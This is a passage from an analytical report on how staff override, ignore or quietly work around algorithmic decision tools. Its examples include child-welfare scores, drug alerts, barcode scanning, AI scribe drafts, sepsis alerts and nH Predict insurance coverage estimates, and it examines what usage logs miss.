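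### What a usage log leaves out

Suppose three child-welfare teams each open a high score of 19 and screen the report out. One team knows that a colleague is already investigating the same family. Another opened the score because procedure required it, but paid no attention to it. The third thinks management introduced scores to check up on the team, and ignores high ones on principle. The log has the same entry for all three: score opened, 19, screened out.

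An evaluator would need to respond differently to each team. Reasoned disagreement may point to a fact the model lacks, while indifference may mean that the tool doesn't help with the decision it is supposed to inform. If staff are protecting their professional turf, the problem may lie in what managers do with the scores, and a more accurate model won't fix it. Sending all three teams for more training would be a mistake, most obviously for the team that was right to disagree with the model.

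Asking people for their reasons helps, but it doesn't settle why they decided as they did. The judges in Pennsylvania often gave several reasons at once, and Pruss had to work out which mattered most. Caseworkers in Douglas County explained what was wrong with a score after they had already decided, so even a sound explanation may not have been the reason for their decision. The county planned for managers to review cases in which a team recommended screening out a report with a high score. Such a review can catch a mistaken decision, but it misses every case in which a team ignored a score that happened to match its recommendation.

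An ignored tool can look influential when workers open the score only after deciding. For example, teams might decide on 100 reports before opening any scores, investigate 60, screen out 40 and never change their minds. If half the reports in each group turn out to have high scores, the decisions will match the scores in 50 cases (30 investigations with high scores and 20 screen-outs with low ones), even though the scores changed nothing. If caseworkers and the model both react to a long family history, they will agree more often, and a manager could truthfully report that staff opened every score and agreed with most of them.

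A tool can also influence decisions that do not follow its scores. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar 1–20 score in another county, covering 4,681 families. Workers consulted the score in at least 73 percent of decisions when they had access to it. They did not investigate more of the high-scoring children, so someone comparing scores with decisions might have concluded that workers were ignoring the score. Yet hospital admissions for child injuries were 21 percent lower than in the control group. Meeting notes suggest that the score led workers to pay more attention to other information, such as family structure and recent changes in circumstances.

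The same might have happened unnoticed in Douglas County, although teams there probably had less opportunity for it because they opened the score after discussing the case. Elsewhere, scores have affected decisions more directly. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo evaluated 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received the score alongside the standard case records. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, so the Douglas County findings don't show that child-welfare staff generally ignore scores. Grimon and Mills and Baron and colleagues could detect an effect because they could compare decisions made with and without the score, which a usage log doesn't allow.

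Agreement can also change for reasons unrelated to the tool's quality. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that, on a child-abuse hotline, less experienced workers' decisions were closer to the scores than those of senior colleagues who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. The senior workers may know things that the model leaves out, or they may be reluctant to change how they work. Either way, if new recruits replace them when they retire, agreement will probably rise, and a manager could easily mistake this for an improvement in the tool.

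## How clinicians dismiss alerts, bypass steps and correct drafts

Hospitals log much more of what their staff do than the courts and child-welfare offices did. When a doctor dismisses a drug warning, the software often stores the time, the drug and the reason she entered. Overrides in medicine are still hard to study, because these records show little about why she dismissed the warning, and some of the riskiest departures from procedure appear in them as full compliance.

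### Alerts that doctors click away

Prescribing alerts typically use fixed rules. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* (2024) describes how the software interrupts anyone who selects a drug that could interact with one the patient already takes. The message explains the possible harm and often recommends monitoring the patient, changing the dose or stopping a drug. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. After an override, many systems prompt the doctor for a reason, which can be picked from a menu.

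Doctors at one tertiary hospital overrode 6,551 of 7,098 drug interaction alerts, or 92 percent, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023). In 33 percent of the overrides, doctors said they would monitor the patient. In 27 percent they said they would adjust the dose as recommended, and in 26 percent they said the patient had already tolerated the combination. They gave no reason for 13 percent and typed their own explanation for 0.6 percent.

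These reasons are weak evidence of what doctors were thinking. Someone in a hurry will pick whichever reason closes the window, so "will monitor" could be a plan or a reflex. The click also doesn't show whether anybody monitored the patient. If the reasons are sincere, the 92 percent is still misleading, because a doctor who adjusts the dose as recommended has largely followed the alert, but the hospital counts her response as an override.

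Override rates also depend heavily on how a hospital sets up its alerts. The most recent figures come from *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (August 2026), a study of a specialty hospital whose software issues alerts at three levels of severity.

| Alert level | Alerts | Prescriptions stopped | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 3,321 | 96.9% |
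| Warning | 68,341 | 37,039 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 517 | 1.0% |

Across all three levels, 67 percent of the prescriptions went ahead despite an alert. If the hospital switched off the reminders, that figure would fall to 44 percent without any doctor changing her behaviour.

Someone has to read the patients' records to find out whether overrides were appropriate. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (2022) reviewed the records for 382 alerts, of which doctors had overridden 200, and judged only 28 of the 382 clinically relevant. Even if doctors had overridden all 28, the other 172 overrides dismissed irrelevant alerts, which is generally the right response. By the same arithmetic, at least 154 of the 182 alerts that doctors did not override were also irrelevant, so an evaluator can't treat an accepted alert as proof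 that the tool was right.

These proportions probably make alerts in general look worse than they are, because the researchers chose 20 medications whose alerts doctors frequently overrode, expecting those alerts to be less relevant. Reviewers also have to decide whether they are judging if an alert's content is appropriate or if it is relevant to the patient. Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, assessed the two separately, since a warning can be pharmacologically correct and still not matter for a particular patient.

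Some alerts deserve dismissal because they reach people at the wrong moment. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes one that asks doctors to verify a patient's home medications, but fires if they open the list before the pharmacist has finished with it. Another, meant to prompt nurses to arrange a suicide assessment, fires because of a diagnosis such as depression on the patient's general problem list, whatever the reason for admission, and nurses can't act on it from the alert itself.

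Logs can also make an alert look more useful than it was. Blijleven and colleagues mention physicians who order the wrong drug on purpose so that the alert will suggest the right one. An evaluator would see a dangerous order that the doctor withdrew after a warning and would probably count it as a prevented error.

### Barcodes on doorframes

Barcode systems check a nurse's work at the bedside. She scans the patient's wristband and the drug package, and the software compares both with the order. If something doesn't match, it raises an alarm, which she can override by giving a reason. She can also override the scan if the scanner can't read a barcode.

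The classic study of how nurses get round these checks is *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), though the equipment has changed since. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied five US hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They observed and shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, attended meetings and took part in one hospital's formal analysis of how the process could fail. They also examined a month of override logs from four of the hospitals, covering more than 300,000 doses. Nurses had overridden the system for 10.3 percent of medications and 4.2 percent of patients.

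Koppel and colleagues identified 15 types of workaround, which they sorted into skipping steps, doing steps out of order and adding unauthorised steps. They found 31 probable causes, including dead batteries, carts that didn't fit through doors, and wristbands that patients had chewed or soaked. Other labels, including some reminding staff to scan the barcode, covered some drug barcodes and made them unreadable.

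The logs usually did not identify these causes. Of the 31,772 medication overrides that the researchers could classify, 24,620 were recorded only as failed scans, with no indication of whether the barcode, the scanner or something else was at fault. A hospital with only the logs would have known that it had a scanning problem, but not whether to buy new scanners or new labels.

Worse, the logs missed some of the most dangerous practices. Nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on doorframes, supply cupboards and carts, or wore several on their sleeves. When a nurse can't scan a soaked wristband and overrides the check, the log records an exception. If she scans a copy from the doorframe instead, the log records that she confirmed the patient's identity, even if she is at the wrong bed. Managers who press nurses to reduce the override rate could therefore cause them to use more copied barcodes,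 while the log shows fewer exceptions.

Most skipped scans change nothing, because the nurse has the right patient and the right drug. A skipped scan is an override only when the scanner would have stopped the nurse, and nobody can identify those cases from the log. For the same reason, Koppel and colleagues could list the errors each workaround might cause but couldn't measure how often it caused them.

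Later researchers have also needed evidence from outside the logs. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (2020) used disguised observation, in which staff don't know what the observer is really studying, at four Dutch hospitals. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* (2025), a review of qualitative studies, still lists missing or unusable barcodes on drugs and wristbands, unreliable connections and interruptions as obstacles.

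### Eleven workarounds that outlasted the launch

Some workarounds disappear once staff get used to a new system. In *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, Boonstra, Jonker and colleagues (2021) studied workarounds that remained at a Dutch hospital more than two years after it had introduced its electronic record. They interviewed 17 staff and observed six users, concentrating on the internal medicine department, and found eleven such workarounds, seven inside the system and four outside it.

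Two of the seven workarounds inside the system changed the order of work. Staff clicked away pop-ups, and physicians started a "visit" before the patient arrived to order blood tests in advance. The other five concerned data entry: copying and pasting text, writing in separate note fields, leaving fields empty, sharing login details and entering false information. Outside the system, staff wrote on paper, kept their own Word and Excel files, gave verbal consent for medication and detached the barcode scanner from its cart.

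Workarounds inside the system tend to leave entries that look normal. One nurse emptied a catheter bag at 11 pm but recorded it as 9.59 pm because the software closed the day at 10 pm. The error is harmless, and nobody reading the chart would notice it. A physician described a more worrying case, in which he had to enter new data in a pop-up before he could prescribe. "You are just going to make it up," he said, because "you just want to get on". The chart may then contain an answer to a safety question he never asked.

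Workarounds outside the system leave a gap or a late entry in the record. If a physician approves a drug by phone and forgets to enter the order later, the record will show that the patient never received it. A nurse at the Dutch hospital took the scanner into patients' rooms at night without the cart to avoid waking them, but any error message would appear on the screen she had left behind. The 2008 barcode study also reported scanners being used away from their carts.

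Staff expected nine of the eleven workarounds to make their work smoother, and the most common risk they named was to patient safety. They thought seven carried both benefits and risks for the same people. Boonstra and colleagues therefore suggest that managers accept some workarounds and discourage others. This is sensible, but the study recorded users' beliefs about the consequences, not patient outcomes. The interviews also had gaps. No physician admitted to sharing login details, although five support staff said it happened. When people share logins, one person's order is recorded under another's name.

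### Drafts that clinicians rewrite before signing

Newer tools write text for clinicians to correct. An ambient AI scribe records a clinician's conversation with a patient, transcribes it and uses a generative model to draft sections of the visit note. The clinician edits the parts she wants to keep and signs the note. Similar models draft replies to patients' messages.

Many of the drafts contain errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Most were recordings or transcripts from existing research collections, and the researchers wrote the other 40. They used an AI model to identify possible errors, had that model and one from another company try to refute each one, and counted only those that survived. By this standard, 31.3 percent of the 565 notes contained at least one error. Two clinicians who checked samples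 upheld 32 of 33 errors. Two of the products wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations.

Fox and colleagues found errors in 28 to 97 percent of a sample of the notes, depending on how strict a standard they applied. A hospital can therefore compare two products' published error rates only if the same method produced both.

Physicians who rated draft notes from their own visits also found serious mistakes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings of 356 drafts from a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. Physicians found omissions in 18 percent of the drafts and made-up information in 11.5 percent. In 19 drafts (5.3 percent), they found an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another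 added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain. These figures are probably too low, since physicians could report only the errors they noticed.

Neither study measured how often clinicians catch such errors in ordinary work. No clinicians edited the notes in Fox and colleagues' study, and the Davis physicians knew they were supposed to look for mistakes. Some errors are probably hard to catch because the drafts read so well. The review *For the record* (2026) warns that fluent AI-drafted notes can still contain omissions and invented details serious enough to change a patient's treatment.

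Other errors are easy to catch. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026), Dutch-speaking cardiologists report that their AI scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, which means "plant care". A cardiologist would notice that before signing the note, but could easily miss that a fluent note leaves out the patient's weight loss, especially at the end of a long clinic.

Studying the corrections later depends on what the hospital or vendor keeps. At Davis, the vendor calculated how much of each draft physicians had changed, but because of technical problems it could supply note-by-note figures for only 960 of the 7,545 notes. Physicians changed 9 percent of the words in the median note and left 143 of the 960 notes (14.9 percent) untouched. Individual physicians changed from 1.9 to 69.3 percent of the words on average. A percentage also doesn't show which words changed,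 and replacing "left" with "right" might matter more than rewriting a paragraph.

The University of California, Irvine, kept both the AI drafts and the final versions of clinicians' notes. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, used software to compare the two versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians. Of 713 groups of edits, 40 percent concerned tests, procedures or other orders, and 27 percent concerned medication. For example, clinicians changed a hospital admission to an emergency visit, and changed the names and doses of drugs. The researchers didn't check whether the drafts or the edits were correct. They also sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so the study can't show how often clinicians sign faulty drafts unchanged.

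Even when a hospital keeps every edit, counting each one as an error would make the tool seem less accurate than it is. In a second study at Irvine, *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 30 clinicians why they made changes. Some were correcting plain mistakes, such as a draft that gave the patient a spouse's transplant history. Others were adding detail to support billing or protecting themselves legally. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus".

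Clinicians can also choose not to use drafted replies to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) covers 35 studies of tools that draft such replies. In trials with real patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and needed to edit nearly all of the ones they used. If the system stores only the sent message, an evaluator can't tell a lightly edited draft from a reply the clinician wrote herself after discarding a bad one.

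Auditing only signed notes overstates the accuracy of an AI scribe's drafts. Suppose 300 of 1,000 drafts contain an error and clinicians fix 240 of them before signing. An auditor will find 60 faulty notes and may conclude that the scribe is right 94 percent of the time, when only 70 percent of its drafts were correct. The mistake becomes dangerous if the hospital then decides that the notes need less review.

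### Sepsis warnings that clinicians ignore

Some alerts come from machine-learning models that predict what will happen to a patient. Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026), in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, describe a nurse paged at 2 am because a model has flagged a patient for possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patient has no fever and seems well, and this is the third such alert of the shift.

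A clinician has good reason to doubt a sepsis alert. An evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals have used, found that at one large academic centre it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and generated alerts for 18 percent of all hospital stays. If 6 of every 100 patients develop sepsis, the model would flag 18 patients at those rates, and only 2 of them would have it. A clinician who ignored every alert would be right about 16 of the flagged patients and dangerously wrong about the other 2.

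The model would also miss 4 patients with sepsis. A doctor who recognises sepsis in one of them and starts treatment has corrected the model's error, but a log of overridden alerts will not include her correction because there was no alert to dismiss.

Logs also can't establish what happened after a warning. A nurse who examines the patient, finds nothing wrong and closes the alert may leave the same record as one who closes it without checking the patient. If a doctor orders antibiotics shortly after an alert, she may have decided to before it appeared. Researchers have studied the accuracy of these models far more than what clinicians do with the predictions. Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, reviewed 275 publications on clinical AI and found that only 13 reported any measure of workflow or process.

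### Fatigue or judgment

Researchers explain high override rates in two ways. The first is that clinicians have seen so many false alarms that they no longer pay attention. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that overriding can become automatic, so that clinicians miss the alerts that could prevent harm. A nurse in the Dutch hospital study said that eventually "you don't even read what the pop-up says". The second is that clinicians override most alerts because they can tell that most are wrong or irrelevant.

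Chart reviews often report the share of overrides that were appropriate, but this share does not distinguish very well between doctors who read alerts and doctors who dismiss them unread. Suppose two doctors each receive 100 alerts, of which 10 are relevant. Doctor A reads every alert and overrides only irrelevant ones. Doctor B reads none and overrides 90 at random. All of Doctor A's overrides are appropriate, but so are about 90 percent of Doctor B's.

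| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 90% | 90% |
| Irrelevant alerts overridden | 90 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Relevant alerts overridden | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Share of overrides that were appropriate | 100% | 90% |

Doctor B's overrides were 90 percent appropriate only because so few of the alerts were relevant. The share of relevant alerts that each doctor overrode is more revealing. To calculate it, reviewers need to assess the alerts that doctors accepted as well as the ones they dismissed, and they need enough relevant alerts to compare the doctors.

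It also helps to check whether overrides vary with facts about the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37 percent). They overrode 845 of 1,412 (60 percent) when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, compared with 37 of 949 (4 percent) when the patient hadn't. They also overrode 30 percent of alerts for patients with the slowest metabolism, compared with 39 percent for the intermediate group.

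This pattern is some evidence that clinicians use judgment, since they would not produce it if they ignored every alert equally. But it doesn't rule out habit. A doctor renewing a familiar prescription may click through the alert without reading it, and a drug that a patient has tolerated so far may still be unsafe for her.

More detailed logs would help explain why clinicians override alerts. If fatigue is the cause, the logs should show clinicians overriding more alerts, including relevant ones, after they have already seen many that day, and closing them within a second or two. If doctors who choose "will monitor" mean it, blood tests or other checks should follow. For sepsis warnings, it would help to know whether anyone examined the patient before closing the alert.

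The same question applies to the 143 notes that the Davis physicians did not edit. Some of those drafts may have needed no changes, and the physicians may not have read others closely. The only way to tell which were which is to compare the notes with recordings of the visits, which the hospital would have to keep.

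## Why workers leave overrides off the record

Workers leave overrides off the record for five main reasons. The software may have no place to record disagreement. Recording may take time the worker doesn't have. The judgment may seem too small to write down. A written reason could later hurt the worker or the client. An employer may count departures from the tool against the worker, which gives her a reason to hide them. Most workers probably have more than one of these reasons.

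### No place for disagreement

*Achieving a Data-driven Risk Assessment Methodology for Ethical AI* (2021) describes a tool that profiles job seekers. A deep-learning model predicts how far someone is from the labour market, and fixed rules then put the person in one of three categories. Caseworkers can change the category for only some of the tool's results. A caseworker who disagrees with a result she can't change has nowhere to enter her objection. If she gives up, or finds the client help some other way, the log will look the same as if she had agreed.

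Other systems have a field for the decision, but it leaves out most of how the decision was reached. Denmark's national labour agency introduced an algorithm that predicts which newly unemployed people risk long-term unemployment. Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021), in *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, held a workshop with about 35 caseworkers from various public services and interviewed five who specialised in job placement. Caseworkers relied heavily on one another's notes and judgment, but the system registered each decision as the work of one person. If two colleagues persuade a caseworker that the prediction is wrong for a particular client, the file will show her decision but not the discussion that led to it.

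### The time it takes to say no

Some tools make it slower to reject a recommendation than to accept it. In November 2024 the *Guardian* reported on training manuals, obtained by the campaign group Privacy International, for a UK Home Office tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases. The Home Office describes the tool as rules-based. Officials had to tick boxes and write an explanation to reject a recommendation about returning someone to their home country, but could accept it without explanation by clicking a button and confirming that they had updated other systems.

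Suppose an official handles 40 recommendations a day and disagrees with eight, and each rejection takes five minutes longer than an acceptance. Recording all her disagreements would add 40 minutes to her day. On a busy day she might follow a few recommendations she doubts, or mark one as accepted and then handle the case her own way. Both would raise the acceptance rate, but only the second would be an unrecorded override.

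Asking for reasons only for rejections is defensible because rejections are rarer and the reasons may help developers find mistakes. If every acceptance also required a reason, many workers would probably just write "agree". But when only rejections require one, a manager who sees a high acceptance rate can't tell how much of it comes from the tool being right and how much from workers avoiding the extra work of rejecting its output.

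Caseworkers often have little time for explanations. An earlier study that Flügge and colleagues cite found that information in Danish job placement was spread across more than 20 IT systems and organisations. Raso found that Ontario's welfare software itself discouraged caseworkers from writing notes.

### Judgments too small to write down

A worker may also leave no record because she doesn't think of what she did as a decision. Volckmar-Eeg and Andresen (2025, *Detective Work and Invisible Assessments*) did fieldwork in frontline offices of Nav, Norway's largest welfare institution, where caseworkers assess whether people need its services. The caseworkers searched for clues across many sources and often didn't document the reasoning behind these searches. Their final assessments rested on many small judgments about context and how to read the information.

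A caseworker might have to decide whether a doctor's letter saying that a client "should avoid heavy lifting" rules out warehouse work. She phones the doctor, or remembers that this doctor tends to understate things, and enters "unable to do manual work". If a tool later uses that entry, her reading of one sentence could change its recommendation. She probably wouldn't think of this as an override, so a rule requiring staff to report overrides would not catch it.

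Workers do record some of this work, but in places where evaluators of the tool don't look. *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (Saxena, 2022) describes an analysis of two years of casenotes written by a team that helps parents reunite with their children. Using topic models, which group words that tend to appear together, the researchers found caseworkers managing medical consent and medication and going with clients to appointments and court hearings. Much of this discretionary work did not appear in the agency's structured data or in the researchers' earlier observations and interviews there.

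Casenotes are a better record than the structured fields. But an algorithm that uses only the structured fields won't reflect the information in the casenotes, and an evaluator who checks the algorithm against those same fields won't find that information either.

### Reasons that could hurt somebody

Caseworkers may know exactly why they departed from a category and still decide not to write the reason down. *We Would Never Write That Down*, a 2021 study by Petersen and colleagues, describes this reluctance at a Danish job centre. Caseworkers there had to fit unemployed people into formal categories, and did so partly by using informal judgments about people's character. They could have documented these judgments but thought it would be wrong to put them in an official record.

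A caseworker may leave out a note that a client seems unreliable because it could follow him for years, and the next caseworker may give it more weight than it deserves. But the unwritten judgment can still affect what happens to him, and he can't dispute something that isn't in his file. A model trained on the files would also lack some of the criteria that caseworkers used.

Caseworkers in the Danish workshop saw more use for AI when it could strengthen their own position, for instance by supporting a request to management for extra resources. This suggests that staff will cite a score when it helps their argument. If they leave it out when it doesn't, their written reasons will make them seem to trust the tool more than they do.

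Written reasons can also become evidence against an employer. In 2019 a medical director at naviHealth, a company that manages care for insurers, wrote that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old patient, no longer met the criteria for nursing-home coverage. The director cited an algorithm's estimate that she would need 16.6 days. The health news site STAT later obtained the records and used them in its reporting. A note from a reviewer saying the estimate was wrong for Walter would also have been awkward, because her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day.

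### What naviHealth told its staff

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, and Medicare Advantage plans are government-funded private alternatives. naviHealth handles the care that plan members receive after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth Group bought the company in 2020 and, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024. naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with records of about six million earlier patients to estimate when the patient will be ready to leave the nursing home.

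The main public evidence about how the company treated its staff is the reporting by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, which the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces. *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024), a summary from the Association of Health Care Journalists, reports that the company gave case managers a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 3 percent of the algorithm's projection, then narrowed it to 1 percent. It also reports that when employees argued that a patient needed longer, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm. *Denied by AI*, STAT's entry for the Online Journalism Awards, adds that employees who did not keep almost exactly to the predicted stays faced dismissal.

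For one patient with an estimated stay of 16.6 days, 1 percent is about four hours. But the award entry describes the target as "overall", so staff may have been able to balance a long stay against a short one. If so, a case manager with 20 patients and an average estimate of 15 days could exceed the estimates by three days in total. One patient who needed another week would use more than twice that allowance unless others left early.

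UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the tool very differently. The company stated that nH Predict helps people plan for a patient's discharge and that naviHealth does not use it to deny care. About 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals) may approve coverage but not refuse it. A coordinator who can't tell whether care is medically necessary refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, physicians who decide without relying on the tool.

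Even on this account, the tool could affect coverage. Coordinators use it to help decide when to review whether a patient still qualifies, although the company says they are responsible for the schedule and use their clinical judgment. A patient whose first review is on day 15 could lose her coverage ten days earlier than one whose first review is on day 25. Coordinators can also approve more days without a physician, but a target for length of stay would discourage them from doing so.

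*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, has more evidence about denials than about instructions to staff. It drew on more than 280,000 pages of documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, according to Blumenthal (2025), the senator whose staff wrote it. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) rose from 8.7 percent in 2019 to 22.7 percent in 2022. The insurers said that predictive technologies did not make the final decisions.

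Axios (2024) reported that UnitedHealthcare's denials of prior authorisation (approval before care begins) rose as it introduced automated processes in general. This rise does not isolate the effect of nH Predict or of the 1 percent target. The target concerned how long patients stayed after admission, and the report also covered rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict.

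### Where the lawsuit stands

The estate of Gene Lokken and other patients or their families are suing UnitedHealth in Minnesota. Their original *Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated from nH Predict, whether or not a patient needed more care. A *Complaint* (2023) against Humana, another insurer that used naviHealth, makes nearly the same allegation. The Humana complaint cites STAT for the 1 percent target, so the lawsuits shouldn't count as independent confirmation of it.

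In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law pre-empts them. Two contract claims survived, and they depend on whether the company kept to its written statement that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. The court will therefore have to consider whether the people who signed the decisions really made them, but it could decide the case without ruling on whether each patient needed more care.

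The plaintiffs then asked for records of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined its staff. UnitedHealth objected that the request invaded employees' privacy and would be very burdensome because personnel files were in at least three databases. It added that the files did not include managers' notes, so they might omit informal reprimands and the reasons for a dismissal. If so, the penalties for overriding the tool may also be partly off the record, and an empty disciplinary file would not prove that nobody had pressured a coordinator.

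In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents, going back to November 2017, on the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about post-acute care. It refused to require disciplinary records for every employee. UnitedHealth had argued that the coordinators' performance targets were irrelevant because coordinators don't deny care, but the court found documents about coordinators directly relevant.

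No court has decided whether the allegations are true. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, UnitedHealth Group denies the paragraph about disciplining staff and notes that the court has not certified a class. Certification would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of other members. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), issued in May, set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the certification motion and a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. Both dates may have changed, because *Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026), issued on 1 September, gave the plaintiffs' experts more time and required the parties to propose new dates for the other deadlines.

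The lawsuit is also the source of a widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate. Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the plaintiffs based this figure on the share of denials reversed on appeal, and that by their account only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denied patients would produce 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Those 18 reversals are worrying, but people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so we cannot assume the same rate for the other 9,980.

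### Adjusters and claims software

Insurance adjusters, who decide what an insurer should pay on a claim, also use software that suggests a figure. Colossus, which several large US car insurers have used, values pain and suffering in injury claims. The adjuster enters injuries, symptoms and treatment from the medical records, and the software applies many fixed rules to produce a settlement range. The adjuster could raise or lower that range by choosing which symptoms to enter, much as the Wisconsin caseworkers did with children's needs.

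But the documented concerns are mostly about managers. Insurers calibrate Colossus using sample claims, and the Consumer Federation of America's *Low Ball* (2012), written partly by a former insider, described how this calibration could lower offers across the board. In 2010 Allstate agreed with state regulators to pay $10 million and improve its oversight of the software. Neither source establishes how often adjusters quietly changed an entry to get a different figure.

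Repair-estimating software leaves a better record. An appraiser selects the damaged parts of a car, and the software supplies prices and labour times from a database. If she types in her own figure, estimates from the American supplier CCC print a symbol beside the line. The symbol doesn't give her reason, and none would appear if she reached a higher total by selecting a standard repair that the car didn't need.

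There is very little evidence on adjusters' unrecorded workarounds. There seems to be no published fieldwork on claims software comparable to Raso's study of welfare offices or Pruss's interviews with judges. Most of the public information comes from lawsuits, regulators, consumer groups and former employees, and focuses on underpayment. An adjuster who pays a claimant more than the software recommends gives the claimant no reason to sue, so these sources would tend to miss generous overrides even if they were common.

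### The case for limiting deviation

Managers have legitimate reasons, including cost, for wanting staff to follow a tool's output closely. Ross and Herman report that for decades nursing homes made large profits by keeping patients as long as possible, and sometimes billed Medicare for care that patients didn't need. Many experts thought some of these patients would do better at home. An insurer that accepts every request for more days will pay for some of this waste, and UnitedHealth points out that Medicare's regulator sees reviews of medical necessity as a way to reduce it.

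Another reason is equal treatment. Two patients with the same injury and the same help at home should get similar coverage, whichever coordinator handles their case. Without a common benchmark, one patient may get an extra week of coverage because she has a sympathetic coordinator or a persistent daughter. Discretion can also be much worse than inconsistent, as it was when Boston housing staff coached the applicants they favoured.

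These are good arguments for giving staff an estimate and asking them to explain large departures from it. They are much weaker as arguments for a 1 percent target, because an estimate based on similar patients can be right on average but wrong for almost every patient. If one patient needs 10 days and another needs 24, an estimate of 17 days for both is correct on average. Sending both home on day 17 treats them the same, but one stays a week too long and the other leaves a week too early.

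An overall target allows for such differences in principle, since long and short stays can cancel out, but a single coordinator may have too few patients for that to happen. Suppose the estimates average 17 days and are unbiased, and patients' real needs vary around them with a standard deviation of eight days. If a coordinator gives each of her 20 patients exactly the right number of days, her average will typically miss the average estimate by 8/√20, or about 1.8 days, whereas the target allows only 0.17 days. Chance alone would make her fail the target about 92 percent of the time, or about 46 percent if the company penalised only stays that were too long.

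A penalty could also lead workers to hide overrides rather than make fewer of them, depending largely on what managers measure. The nurses who scanned copied barcodes could keep their override rate down because the log recorded only the scan. Length of stay is much harder to disguise, since the nursing home bills for each day. A penalty for long stays at naviHealth would probably reduce the overrides themselves, because coordinators would stop approving extra days.

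The remaining way to hide an override would be to distort the inputs. nH Predict uses a patient's physical function, so a coordinator who could influence how that was recorded could make the patient look weaker, get a longer estimate and meet the target with a longer stay. No public evidence indicates that naviHealth staff did this. If they had, new patients' recorded function would have worsened after the company tightened the target, even though the patients were no sicker, and nH Predict's estimates would have seemed to match actual stays more closely.

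## Whether overrides catch errors or add them

Workers who often depart from a tool's outputs may be correcting its errors or adding new ones. To find out which, researchers usually compare the tool's stored outputs with workers' decisions. This method detects every visible departure, declared or not, but misses input adjustment. Most of the evidence is therefore about workers who set an output aside, and very little is about people like the Ontario caseworkers who typed in false addresses.

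Researchers also have to work out which decisions were right, and the decision itself often prevents them from finding out. If a hotline worker closes a report of child abuse, nobody visits the family, and the county may never learn whether the child was in danger.

### A glitch at a child-abuse hotline

The best evidence that workers catch errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault showed hotline staff wrong risk scores. In August 2016 the county introduced a statistical model that scores each report of possible child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. The model estimates the risk that the child will be removed from home and the risk that somebody will report the child again, and displays the higher score. The worker then decides whether to send an investigator. If the removal score is 18 or more, the report is flagged and the worker needs a supervisor's approval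 to close it.

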